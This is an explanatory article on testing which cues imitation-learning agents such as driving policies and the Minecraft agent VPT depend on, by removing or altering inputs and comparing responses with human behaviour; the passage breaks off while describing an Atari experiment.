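# Testing which inputs an imitation agent relies on by removing or altering cues

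## Why matching human behaviour does not reveal the agent's reasons

An imitation agent is a computer program that learns to act by reproducing recorded actions, usually those of people playing a game, driving a car or steering a robot arm. Developers build such agents because recording people who already do these tasks well is easier than writing rules for driving or an open-ended game. The recordings contain what the person saw and did, but not which parts of the scene led to each action. A program can therefore reproduce the actions by relying on parts of the picture that no driver or player would treat as a reason to act. Researchers check for this by removing or altering something the agent perceives or remembers and observing whether its behaviour changes where a person's would. An agent's "reasons" here are the inputs its actions depend on, with no claim about whether it thinks.

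### Behaviour cloning

The basic training method is behaviour cloning: supervised training of a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. A policy is the function, nowadays almost always a neural network, that turns what the agent receives into an action. In the usual probabilistic version, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and related fields, also gives, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this sum as small as possible:

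−Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

Here o_t is the observation at time t, a_t is the action that the demonstrator took, and π_θ is the probability that the network assigns to that action. The sum is small when the network assigns high probability to the demonstrator's actions. No term in it represents why the demonstrator acted. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of human gaze to guide training, notes that demonstrations alone provide no mechanism for making a policy rely only on the causal factors.

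Videos of people performing tasks often don't record their actions. A Minecraft video on the web, for example, shows the player's screen but not the keyboard. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a 2022 paper from OpenAI, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues paid contractors to play while software logged their keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers from a stretch of video which keys the player pressed at each frame. The model got 90.6% of key presses right on contractor play held back from training. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video and trained a policy to imitate the labelled play. The inverse dynamics model uses frames from before and after each moment, so it can infer a key press from its effects, whereas the policy has to act using only present and past frames.

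More recent projects get their labels differently. *NitroGen*, a game-playing model, takes its labels from videos with an on-screen overlay of the player's controller inputs. But these labels still record only which button the player pressed. Some versions of VPT were also trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy using rewards instead of examples, so anyone testing "VPT" has to state which version they used.

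### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of what can go wrong. In this thought experiment, two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network that receives it has learned to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause. De Haan and colleagues also found this pattern in agents they trained.

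A cue is any identifiable part of what the agent receives, such as an object, a screen element, a speed reading or a past frame. The pedestrian in front of the car is a causal cue, because it influenced the driver's action and changing it should change the action. The light is a nuisance cue, because it correlates with the action in the recordings but did not influence it. A shortcut is a learned rule that uses a nuisance cue and works only while the correlation holds. Causal confusion is the failure in which a cloned policy treats a nuisance cue as the reason for the action.

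In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 frames, a driver brakes ten times, for ten frames each time, and always because a pedestrian is ahead. The brake light lags the brake by one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is therefore wrong in the first frame of each braking episode, when the light is still off, and in the first frame after it, when the light is still on. That makes 20 errors in 1,000 frames, or 98% accuracy. Further recordings of the same driver would give the same 98%, so testing on held-out data would not reveal the shortcut.

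If the rule drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the rule does not brake and the light stays off. The rule never starts braking, whatever is in the road. (If something else switched the light on, the rule would brake and never stop.) Half of its 20 errors had fallen on the frames in which a braking episode begins, which were the only frames where the driver decided to brake before the light showed it.

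The shortcut can match the driver's behaviour better than the correct rule, because human reaction time alone can make an action's effect a better predictor of the action than its cause. If each pedestrian comes into view three frames before the driver reacts, and nothing else changes, the rule "brake when a pedestrian is ahead" brakes three frames early in each of the ten episodes. It makes 30 errors, compared with 20 for the shortcut based on the light.

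Masking the dashboard would fix this agent, but agents can get the same information from other inputs. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, describe agents that receive several past frames as well as the current one. Together, the frames show how the car has just been moving, and so roughly what the driver was just doing. Since actions change smoothly, repeating the last one is nearly always right. An agent that learns to do this, called a "copycat", brakes late or not at all for a pedestrian, although its loss is low on both the training and held-out recordings. The low held-out loss distinguishes this fault from overfitting, where a network memorises its training data and fails on new data of the same kind. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) examines the same fault in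 systems that plan a car's path, which seem to perform well while they depend on unintended correlations.

According to the appendices of *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), the images given to the policy include the hand animation that Minecraft shows when the player presses the attack key. A player must hold that key for 60 consecutive actions to gather one log from a tree. A rule that attacks whenever the hand is already swinging would therefore match nearly every frame of the chopping but miss the player's decision to start. The appendices do not report that VPT learned such a rule, but the hand animation is the sort of cue that a test should change.

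### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop evaluation runs the agent on recorded inputs and compares its outputs with the recorded actions. In a closed-loop evaluation, the agent's own actions determine what it sees next. The brake-light rule is 98% accurate in open loop but useless in closed loop, because a human driver's braking turned on the light in the recordings.

Causal confusion is one of several reasons an agent with low validation loss can drive poorly in closed loop. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a widely used driving simulator, describes the more general cause. Training covers situations the expert reached, but the agent's own small errors carry it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where the errors can compound. The paper concludes that low validation loss is necessary for driving ability but not sufficient. Poor closed-loop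 driving is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it does not identify one.

Human players press nothing in 35% of their actions, but an early cloned VPT model pressed nothing in more than 95%. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that dropping no-input frames from the training data generally helped. A policy that copied its own last action would get stuck in inactivity like this, but the paper does not establish that this was the cause. A model can also match human play less closely without performing notably worse. The loss of Baker and colleagues' main model on contractor play began to rise after seven passes through the data, with no notable decline in what the model achieved in the game.

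### Observing a cue and setting it

Standard notation distinguishes a cue that predicts an action from a cue that produces it. If A is the action and X is the cue, p(A | X) is the probability of the action among those moments when the cue happened to have a certain value, and p(A | do(X)) is the probability of the action when somebody sets the cue to that value, whatever it would otherwise have been. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a lawn sprinkler. Finding the sprinkler on is evidence about the season, because the season influences when it runs, but turning it on by hand overrides that influence and so provides no such evidence.

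In the 1,000 invented frames (with a driver who reacts at once), the light is on in 100 frames and the driver brakes in 90 of them, so p(brake | light on) = 0.9. The light is off in the other 900 frames and the driver brakes in 10 of them, so p(brake | light off) is about 0.01. A cloned policy learns from this difference. But if someone wired the light to a switch, the driver would still brake only for pedestrians, in 100 of the 1,000 frames, so p(brake | do(light on)) and p(brake | do(light off)) would both be 0.1. For the shortcut rule, these probabilities are 1 and 0.

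Behaviour cloning estimates how probable each of the expert's actions is in a given state, but questions about reasons are causal. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) defines the causal question as how the expert's action would change if someone set the current state, and notes that probabilities estimated from the demonstrations do not answer it. The problem is worse when the demonstrator had information that the agent lacks. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases in which cloning matches the expert's performance and a driving case in which it does not, because the imitator's inputs differ from the expert's and something unrecorded influenced the demonstrations.

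De Haan and colleagues found that statistics on recordings could not reliably separate the causes of an expert's actions from nuisance cues in MountainCar, a small control task in which a car has to get out of a valley. The expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning. They first measured how much information each input gave about the expert's action. The two true causes scored 0.377 and 0.707 bits, while a nuisance cue, a copy of the previous action, scored 0.654, well above one of the causes. They then applied a standard remedy, measuring how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three scores fell below 0.03 bits, and the nuisance cue scored highest. When the past mechanically determines the present, the present state adds almost no information to the past, whether or not the expert responded to it. They concluded that identifying the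 causes requires intervention.

### Two edits and four outcomes

An edit deliberately changes one cue and holds everything else fixed. Two edits are enough to detect the brake-light rule. If the light is switched on while the road is empty, a person drives on, but an agent following the rule brakes. If the light is switched off while a pedestrian is ahead, a person brakes, but the agent drives on. Each combination occurs only ten times in the invented recording, at the edges of the braking episodes, but an experimenter can create as many examples as the test requires.

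Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, turned this pair into a score. Their toy driver receives one bit for an obstacle, one bit for whether the brake was on a step earlier, and three inputs of random noise. The score is

c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | light, no obstacle)

A policy that brakes with probability 0.98 in the first situation and 0.02 in the second scores about 3.9 (with natural logarithms), a policy that cannot tell them apart scores 0, and the brake-light rule scores far below 0. All the networks with at least one non-linear layer came close to the causal solution, and deeper ones got there faster. Shortcuts are therefore not inevitable, but the toy setup favours the causal rule. Its training data contain only optimal behaviour, so braking for obstacles fits every frame, and they include none of the late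 human reactions described above that favoured the brake light.

Yue and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters to imitate more than 8,300 hours of human play in commercial 3D games. The models receive the screen and their own past actions. The researchers replaced random frames with frames from other scenes, kept the action history unchanged, and measured how much the predictions changed. The predictions changed more in larger models and with more data, except when data were very scarce. This is good evidence that scale makes models copy past actions less. It does not show which part of the picture the models relied on instead, since a policy that relied on an irrelevant object on the screen would also react to the swaps. The same paper found that including past actions as an input, which invites copying, made the model's play look more human because it held keys down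 over several frames as people do.

The result of any edit depends on two questions, whether a person would change their behaviour and whether the agent does.

| | The agent's behaviour changes | The agent's behaviour does not change |
|---|---|---|
| **A person's would change** (pedestrian removed) | The agent probably uses a causal cue, if the change goes in the right direction | The agent ignores or fails to detect a causal cue, or another cue carries the same information |
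| **A person's would not change** (brake light switched) | The agent probably relies on a nuisance cue, unless the editing itself disturbed it | The agent does not need this nuisance cue here, though it may use others |

Editing a cue is more informative when the agent responds differently from a person than when their responses match. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) placed a villager in brown clothes under green leaves, and VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk and punched it to death. Watching VPT gather logs accurately would not have revealed this mistake. Matches are easier to get, especially when neither the person nor the agent reacts. An agent that never brakes, for example, passes every test that switches a light human drivers would ignore. Distinguishing this agent from a good driver requires an edit that a person would respond to, such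 as putting a pedestrian in the road.

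## How to design an edit, its controls and its measure

Before testing whether a driving agent brakes because of pedestrians, a researcher has to decide six things: which cue to test, what a person would do if the cue changed, how to edit the cue, which control edit to compare it with, how to measure the response, and what result would settle the question. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits 26 methods of explaining models into one framework, which describes each method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Tests of imitation agents need the extra decisions because they compare the agent with a person.

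### From a question to a decision rule

The researcher has to find the cue in every input that carries it. A pedestrian may appear in two cameras, in the points from a laser scanner and in several past frames, and erasing one copy leaves the others. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from the front camera only, so they excluded frames in which another camera also showed the pedestrian. For the one agent with a laser scanner, they also deleted the matching points.

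The claim about the cue should also be one that an experiment could refute. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers interpret saliency maps, which colour the parts of a game screen that most affect an agent's output. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers, and only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Their remedy is a fixed form of claim: certain objects matter, because the agent has learned to recognise a certain thing, and a certain behaviour results. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, one such claim is that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel through the bricks and aims the ball at it. If so, the highlighted area should move when the tunnel moves. They mirrored the wall, and the highlighting did not follow the tunnel. (These agents learned by reinforcement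 learning alone, without imitation.)

The prediction about people needs a direction as well as a yes or no. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, give a formal definition for the case where nothing should change. If X is the scene, Y the path the car took and f the true relation between them, an edit ΔX is non-causal when

f(X + ΔX) = f(X) = Y

The recording shows only what the driver did with everything in place, so it can't provide f. The test therefore needs a human reference, which is evidence of what a person would do under the same edit. The researcher should write down the prediction before running the test, because almost any change can be explained afterwards, for example by attributing slowing to caution or speeding up to a clear road. Yang and colleagues derived seven predictions from frames recorded in Boston, and fixed both the predictions and the rules for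 judging them before computing any results for Singapore.

A control edit is similar in size to the test edit but should not change the correct action, so it measures the effect of editing itself. The decision rule sets how large the response must be, in which direction, and by how much it must exceed the response to the control. Yang and colleagues count a response as avoiding a pedestrian only if the planned path moves by at least half a metre and this adds at least half a metre of clearance. If they also have a version of the picture darkened to look like night, the path must move further than it does in response to the darkening.

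### Kinds of edit

Researchers call the removal of a cue ablation, but they can rarely remove a cue without putting something in its place.

| Edit | How it works | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion from a structured scene | Drops one entry from the list of road users that the agent receives | An emptier scene, in which the other road users still behave as if the missing one were there |
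| Painting over | Fills the area with black, grey or an average colour | The outline and position of the patch |
| Inpainting | Fills the area with background generated by an image model | Shadows, reflections and faint seams |
| Freezing | Repeats an old frame | A realistic but outdated picture |
| Swapping | Inserts content from another scene | New cues, in a combination that may make no sense |
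| Changing the game or simulator | Alters the world and lets the program draw it as usual | Side effects elsewhere in the game |

Deletion from a structured scene is the cleanest of these edits, provided the deletion is complete. In the driving data that Roelofs and colleagues used, every road user has a flag that marks whether its measurements are valid at each moment. They deleted a road user by setting this flag to false throughout, then checked that each model ignored the road user's remaining data, because a model that skipped the flag could still have used the position.

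Painting over part of an image is the easiest edit to make, but it can add information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random squares covering half of each picture given to an image classifier. Its answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which suggests that it was classifying the pattern of black squares. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that filling an area with any fixed value does not necessarily remove information, and recommends inpainting or blurring instead. In a driving test, however, blurring can leave part of the cue in place, because a blurred pedestrian is still an upright shape in the road.

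Freezing a camera image, unlike blacking it out, leaves the agent with information that was once correct. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two edits on robot arms. With the wrist camera frozen, the arm's movement commands stayed almost the same as normal for the first 20 steps (one second), but later bore almost no relation to the normal commands. A one-second test would therefore have made the frozen camera look harmless.

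When researchers swap content, they also have to consider what they put in. If they replace an empty stretch of road with one from another street and the agent brakes, it may be responding to a parked van in the new stretch.

In a game or simulator, researchers can edit the underlying state instead of the image. Atrey and colleagues distinguish edits that distort only the pixels from edits that change the state and let the game render the result. They also distinguish state edits that preserve the concept under study, such as reflecting a symmetrical scene, from "fat-hand" edits, which unintentionally alter other relevant things. Deleting a pedestrian from a traffic simulator could be a fat-hand edit, because cars that had stopped for the pedestrian would drive on, and the agent might respond to the cars.

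Hiding an object is a different edit from removing it. Suh and colleagues stopped one camera from showing chosen objects but left the physics unchanged, so the arm could still bump into them. This tests whether the arm needs to see the objects through that camera. Removing them from the simulation would also change what the arm can touch.

### Is the agent responding to the missing cue or to the damage?

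The main objection to all these tests is that an edited input may be unlike anything in the agent's training data. The agent may then respond to the damage caused by the edit rather than to the missing cue.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of intact pictures. Accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, but networks trained from scratch on pictures with the same damage reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures still held most of the information a network needed, but the original network had never learned to use pictures in that state.

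The damage an edit does to an image can also affect a model's output more than the content it covers. Jain and colleagues found that their classifier, a convolutional network, quickly changed its answers even when they blacked out the least relevant parts of a picture first. Similarly, if a researcher covered a cyclist with a black rectangle, a driving agent might mistake the rectangle for an obstacle and still brake, and the researcher would conclude that the agent ignores cyclists.

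Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual wording of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing part of the input is undoubtedly what changed the output. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar is asking about a different model. They object instead that the response to an unfamiliar input depends on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting weights. They imagine a classifier that learns whether single words are positive or negative, and a researcher who tests it by replacing the word with a placeholder that never appeared in training. The classifier's answer to the placeholder cannot have come from the data, yet every importance score is a comparison with that answer. By the same argument, two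 driving agents that differ only in their random seed could drive alike on ordinary roads and respond in opposite ways to the same black square.

How much this matters depends on the question. Suh and colleagues wanted to know what a robot will do when its camera fails, so its response to a black picture was the result they needed. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent had been using the pedestrian has to separate the two effects, and there are several ways to try.

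A researcher can make control edits of equal size by inpainting patches of empty road, or by deleting as many irrelevant road users as relevant ones. If erasing a pedestrian moves the planned path by 0.6 metres and erasing an equal patch of empty road moves it by 0.1 metres, the pedestrian accounts for most of the movement. Subtracting the two is only approximate, because the shifts may point in different directions. The control has to match the edit in shape and place as well as in area. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that removing scattered pixels can change a classifier's output more than removing pixels in an orderly way, so scattered dots would be too harsh a control for one solid patch.

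To check whether an edit has removed a pedestrian, a researcher can run a separate network trained to detect pedestrians on the edited image. This catches failed erasures, but it does not show that the image looks natural. The agent could still respond to a seam or leftover shadow that the detector does not register.

Edits made in the game or simulator avoid seams, because the program draws the changed world as it draws every other frame. Atrey and colleagues recommend them for this reason. But a correctly drawn scene may still be unlike the training data. Minecraft correctly drew the villager fenced in under the leaves, but few recordings of human play can have contained such a scene. Deletion from a structured scene has the same weakness. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that scenes with few road users may be rare in the training data, which would explain part of the models' response when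 many road users are deleted at once.

The remaining approach is to make masked inputs familiar by masking at random during training. Jain and colleagues trained a convolutional network on pictures with a random half of the patches hidden, which made it much less likely to change its answer when they masked patches later. For text classifiers, Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every training example with the same correct answer, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. Jain and colleagues also found that vision transformers largely avoid the problem without such training. A vision transformer processes a picture as a set of patches, so a researcher can leave some out without filling the gap. Other designs give the policy an extra input that marks what is missing.

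Masking inputs at random during training answers the objection best, but it produces a different agent. Suh and colleagues trained a robot-arm policy with one camera's picture blacked out in 20% of the examples. When that camera later went black, the policy put more of its attention on the other camera. The training had taught it to fall back on other inputs, which is useful on a robot but makes it harder to test what the original policy relied on. When researchers cannot retrain an agent, they have only control edits, detectors and, where one exists, the simulator.

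### Response measures

The response measure is the number that says how far behaviour moved after an edit. For an agent that outputs probabilities, let p(a) be the probability of action a on the original input and q(a) its probability on the edited input. The simplest measures are the change in probability and the change in log-probability:

q(a) − p(a)

log q(a) − log p(a)

If the probability of braking falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the change in probability is −0.1 and the change in log-probability is −0.22, using natural logarithms. If it falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the changes are −0.0009 and −2.3. The change in probability is therefore small even for large relative changes in rare actions, while the change in log-probability can be large for changes that would never affect the driving. Both are small for near-certain actions. If the probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, both are about −0.0009,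 although the agent has become ten times as likely not to brake. The change in log-odds, where the odds are p(a) / (1 − p(a)), is −2.3 in this case.

Agents are often nearly certain of their next action. Jucys and colleagues report that the version of VPT tuned by reinforcement learning often gives attacking a probability above 99.99% when a tree is directly in front of it. They used both measures, and disabling single outputs inside the network noticeably changed VPT's actions only when it was uncertain. An edit made while the agent is chopping may therefore show no effect, so it is better to test around the moments when a person decides to start or stop.

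An agent usually chooses among many actions, and a divergence compares the whole distributions. Two common choices are the total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

Suppose that an agent turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.4 and otherwise keeps still. After an edit, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The total variation distance is 0.2 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.12. Neither number would change if the edit had made right turns more likely by the same amount. Either measure therefore shows that the agent responded, but not whether it became more likely to turn towards a danger or away from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also becomes infinite if the edit reduces a possible action's probability to zero.

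Driving agents often output a planned path instead of a choice between actions. The usual measure is the mean displacement between the path X planned on the original input and the path Y planned on the edited one:

D(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ ‖X_t − Y_t‖

where the sum runs over n moments in the plan. Yang and colleagues compare plans at every tenth of a second over 2.5 seconds. This measure mixes up changes of speed with changes of course. A plan that goes 1 metre per second faster along the same line is displaced by 1.25 metres on average over 2.5 seconds, while a swerve of half a metre that clears a pedestrian scores at most 0.5. It needs a companion that has a sign, such as the change in distance to the pedestrian. Some planners also draw their paths at random, and then two runs on the same picture differ before anyone has edited anything. Yang and colleagues fixed the random seed of one such planner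 so that both runs used the same random numbers.

Another option is to compare each path with the one the human driver took. Roelofs and colleagues measured the error of the closest of six predicted paths, and found that edits often reduced this error. If the error rises by 0.4 metres in one scene and falls by 0.4 metres in another, the average change is zero although the model responded in both. They therefore averaged the size of the change and ignored its sign:

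Abs(Δ) = (1/n) Σ |e′_i − e_i|

where e_i and e′_i are the errors in scene i before and after the edit, and n is now the number of scenes. The human path is also only one of several reasonable ways to drive, so they added a measure that does without it. They laid a grid of half-metre squares over the road and divided the number of squares that both sets of predicted paths crossed by the number that either set crossed. This shows whether the paths changed shape but disregards their speeds and probabilities. Distances and absolute changes share a further trap: they can never be negative, so any edit with any effect at all gives an average above zero. The baseline for judging them is the control edit's score.

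Task success, the share of attempts that the agent completes in closed loop, is the measure closest to what users care about, but it is also the coarsest. An agent may succeed by a different route after losing a cue, or fail for unrelated reasons. Suh and colleagues found that black and frozen cameras could produce similarly low success rates while the robot arm moved in very different ways. In closed loop, once the edited agent takes a different action, it faces a different scene, so its later actions respond to that scene as well as to the edit. And when an agent samples its actions from its probabilities, a researcher may need hundreds of runs to detect a change. It makes sense to measure probabilities or planned paths on identical inputs first, and then use task success to find out whether the change matters in practice.

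### Redundant cues

An agent may use a cue and still not respond when it is removed, because another cue leads to the same action. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians blocking a car's path. Removing one doesn't change what a careful driver does, since the other is still in the way. The table also includes two faulty agents, each of which detects only one of the pedestrians.

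| Pedestrian A | Pedestrian B | Careful driver | Agent that detects only A | Agent that detects only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | brakes | brakes | brakes |
| removed | present | brakes | drives on | brakes |
| present | removed | brakes | brakes | drives on |
| removed | removed | drives on | drives on | drives on |

If a researcher removes one pedestrian at a time, the careful driver still brakes each time, and the researcher might conclude that pedestrians do not matter to this driver. The faulty agents would appear more attentive, because each responds to one of the removals. Removing both pedestrians corrects the mistake, because the careful driver then drives on. But that removal gives the same result in all three columns, so the researcher also needs the single removals to tell the three apart. The researcher could also start from the empty road and add one pedestrian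 at a time, and the careful driver would brake for each. With k cues there are 2^k combinations, or 1,024 for ten cues, so in practice researchers have to choose which groups to test, based on which cues seem likely to stand in for one another.

Nuisance cues can be redundant too. If an agent can infer from either the brake light or the past frames that it is already braking, masking only the light won't change its behavior, so it will pass the test while still using the shortcut.

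Retraining makes this problem worse. Suppose an agent uses only the brake light and ignores the past frames. The researcher removes the light from all the recordings and trains a new agent, which learns the same shortcut from the past frames and matches the recordings just as well. The researcher may then conclude that the first agent never needed the light. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) identifies this as a general distortion, which arises because a new network can use information in the edited data that the original network ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy after retraining may not fall until a whole set of redundant inputs is removed. They therefore removed increasing shares of each picture, from 10% to 90%, and looked for a sudden drop in accuracy.

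### Pairing causal and nuisance edits

An agent may respond to a causal cue for a different reason than a person would. An agent that brakes for any tall, dark shape will brake for a pedestrian and drive on once the pedestrian is removed, as a person would. If the pedestrian is replaced with a shadow of the same outline, the agent will still brake, but a person would drive over the shadow. Each such edit eliminates some of the rules the agent might be following, but no finite number of edits leaves only one. Passing a test therefore shows at most that the agent behaved like a person under the edits tried.

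Tests of indifference have a simpler flaw: a blind agent passes them all, like the agent that never brakes. Yang and colleagues score how steady an agent's plan stays when they erase a pedestrian who required no reaction:

SP = exp(−D / 0.5 m)

Here D is the mean displacement between the plans with and without the pedestrian. An agent that cannot detect pedestrians has D = 0 and so gets the perfect score of 1. They therefore read this score alongside another, which measures how much safer the plan becomes when a dangerous pedestrian is visible. The same agent scores 0 on that measure. An agent whose plan changes sharply after every edit has the opposite fault. It responds to every causal cue but fails every test that requires its plan to stay the same.

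Researchers should report the results for causal and nuisance edits separately and require a minimum size for the causal response. Averaging the results would hide both faults. If half of the edits are causal and half are nuisance edits, an agent that ignores every edit and an agent that reacts to every edit each give the expected response half of the time. The ratio of the causal response to the nuisance response can also mislead. If an agent's plan moves by 2 centimetres when the pedestrian disappears and by 1 centimetre when the lighting changes, the ratio is 2, but the agent would still hit the pedestrian.

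The best pairs use the same kind of edit in two situations. Erasing a pedestrian from the car's path is a causal edit, and erasing a similar pedestrian from the pavement is usually a nuisance edit. The erased patches can be of similar size, so damage to the picture should affect both cases about equally, while a human driver would respond only to the first edit. Yang and colleagues make this distinction by checking whether the path the agent plans without the pedestrian would come within a metre of that pedestrian. Because this depends on each agent's plan, the set of dangerous scenes may differ between agents, and it will be small for an agent that plans very short paths.

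## What people do when the same cues are removed

Researchers judge an agent's response to an edit against a human reference, which can be one of four kinds of evidence.

| Human reference | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People given the same edit | Whether, and how far, their behaviour changes | Whether other people would respond alike, or the same people in other conditions |
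| People asked which cues matter | Which cues they consider relevant | Whether those cues affect what they do |
| Recorded human behaviour | What people did with every cue in place | What they would have done without one of them |
| Eye tracking | Where people looked, and when | Whether they used what they looked at |

Giving people the same edit is the only method that measures their response, because the other methods don't change the cue for the person. It is slow, and it usually requires a game or simulator because researchers can't erase a pedestrian from a real street.

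Asking people which cues they use is easier than removing the cues, and labellers can mark which road users matter to a recorded driver even in scenes too dangerous to stage. But *GABRIL* notes that asking an expert about every moment of a demonstration would be prohibitively expensive. Skilled drivers may also not know which parts of the view guide their practised movements.

Recorded behaviour is the easiest to obtain, because the agent's training data already contain it. Researchers can compare the agent's path with the one the human driver took, but the driver was responding to the unedited scene. They could look for similar moments without a pedestrian, but traffic and speed may also differ in those moments. That comparison gives p(A | X), but the question is about p(A | do(X)).

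### Drivers who see only strips of road

In *Which Parts of the Road Guide Steering*, Land and Horwood (1995) removed parts of the road from drivers' view. A driver on a winding road has to match the curve and keep a proper distance from the lane edges. In all the models of the time, drivers watch the road ahead, typically at the point they will reach in about one second, but the models differed in how drivers do the two tasks.

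*The Two-point Visual Control Model of Steering* reviews an experiment in which Land and Horwood showed drivers only one or two strips of the road in a simple simulator. Each strip covered one degree of the driver's field of view, about half the width of a thumb at arm's length. At moderate to high speeds, drivers needed to see both a near and a distant part of the road to steer accurately. At lower speeds, the near part was enough. Land and Horwood concluded that drivers use the distant part to estimate the curve and the near part to see their position in the lane.

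Based on this result, hiding the distant road should make a person's steering worse at high speed but not at low speed. If a driving agent steers equally well at both speeds without the distant road, it does not need that cue at high speed, as people do. A test at low speed alone could not detect this difference.

Kolff (2019), in *Investigating the Use of Visual Information in Lane Keeping Tasks*, a master's thesis from Delft, reports that similar experiments failed to reproduce the finding and that their results depended on the set-up, including the type of display. Display timing is one possible reason. Cloete and Wallis, in *Visuomotor control of steering*, measured an average delay of 68.5 milliseconds in a display that updated 72 times a second, and 121.7 milliseconds at 7.2 updates a second. A driver using the slower display steers using older images, and might need to see parts of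 the road that they could do without on a faster one.

Kolff also objects that the earlier experiments measured only how accurately drivers kept to the road, even though drivers can steer in different ways and be equally accurate. He repeated the experiment with 12 drivers at the original speed of 16.9 metres per second (about 61 km/h), tracked their eyes and fitted a model of how they steered. When two strips were visible, the drivers looked between them, at the part of the screen that hid the road, and the model's aim points were there too. Kolff interprets this to mean that the drivers combined the two strips into one estimate of their error rather than responding to two separate points. Even a direct experiment on people can therefore show that they need a cue without showing how they use it.

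### New players and redrawn games

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, hid visual cues that let people use what they already know about games. In their platform game, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. They redrew the game in several ways but kept its rules, rewards and shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and told them the controls but not the goal. Each person played only one version.

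| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
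| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| All these cues hidden together | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

Hiding which things were objects slowed people more than hiding what the objects were. The players' routes help explain why the plain blocks slowed them. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. Many people gave up on the hardest version, even after Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the people who quit would have taken the longest, the 20-minute average understates the effect.

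Dubey and colleagues checked whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see by training a learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for it. The agent learned by reinforcement, with an extra reward for curiosity, and had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. It took about as long to learn with plain blocks, decoys or textured empty space as it did with the original pictures. It needed nearly twice as many steps when platforms and ladders no longer looked alike, which they attribute to its convolutional network, a design that treats similar patterns similarly. The check supports their explanation only weakly, because they averaged just five successful runs, and so few could miss a moderate difference.

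The experiment measures which cues help a newcomer learn the game. Testing a trained agent is different because the agent has already learned its task when the cue disappears. Someone who knew the original game well might have finished the redrawn one by remembering the layout, and many players of the hardest version said they could finish it only by memorising it.

People also don't always respond in the best way. In another game, with a princess and hidden rewards, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. A test of human-like behaviour should count going to the princess as a match, even though it earns less reward.

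### Experienced players and simplified games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used a design closer to a test of a finished agent. People and agents learned an ordinary Atari game, then played a version changed by overwriting the game's memory as it ran. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle froze while the ball travelled towards the player. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, all the cars stopped.

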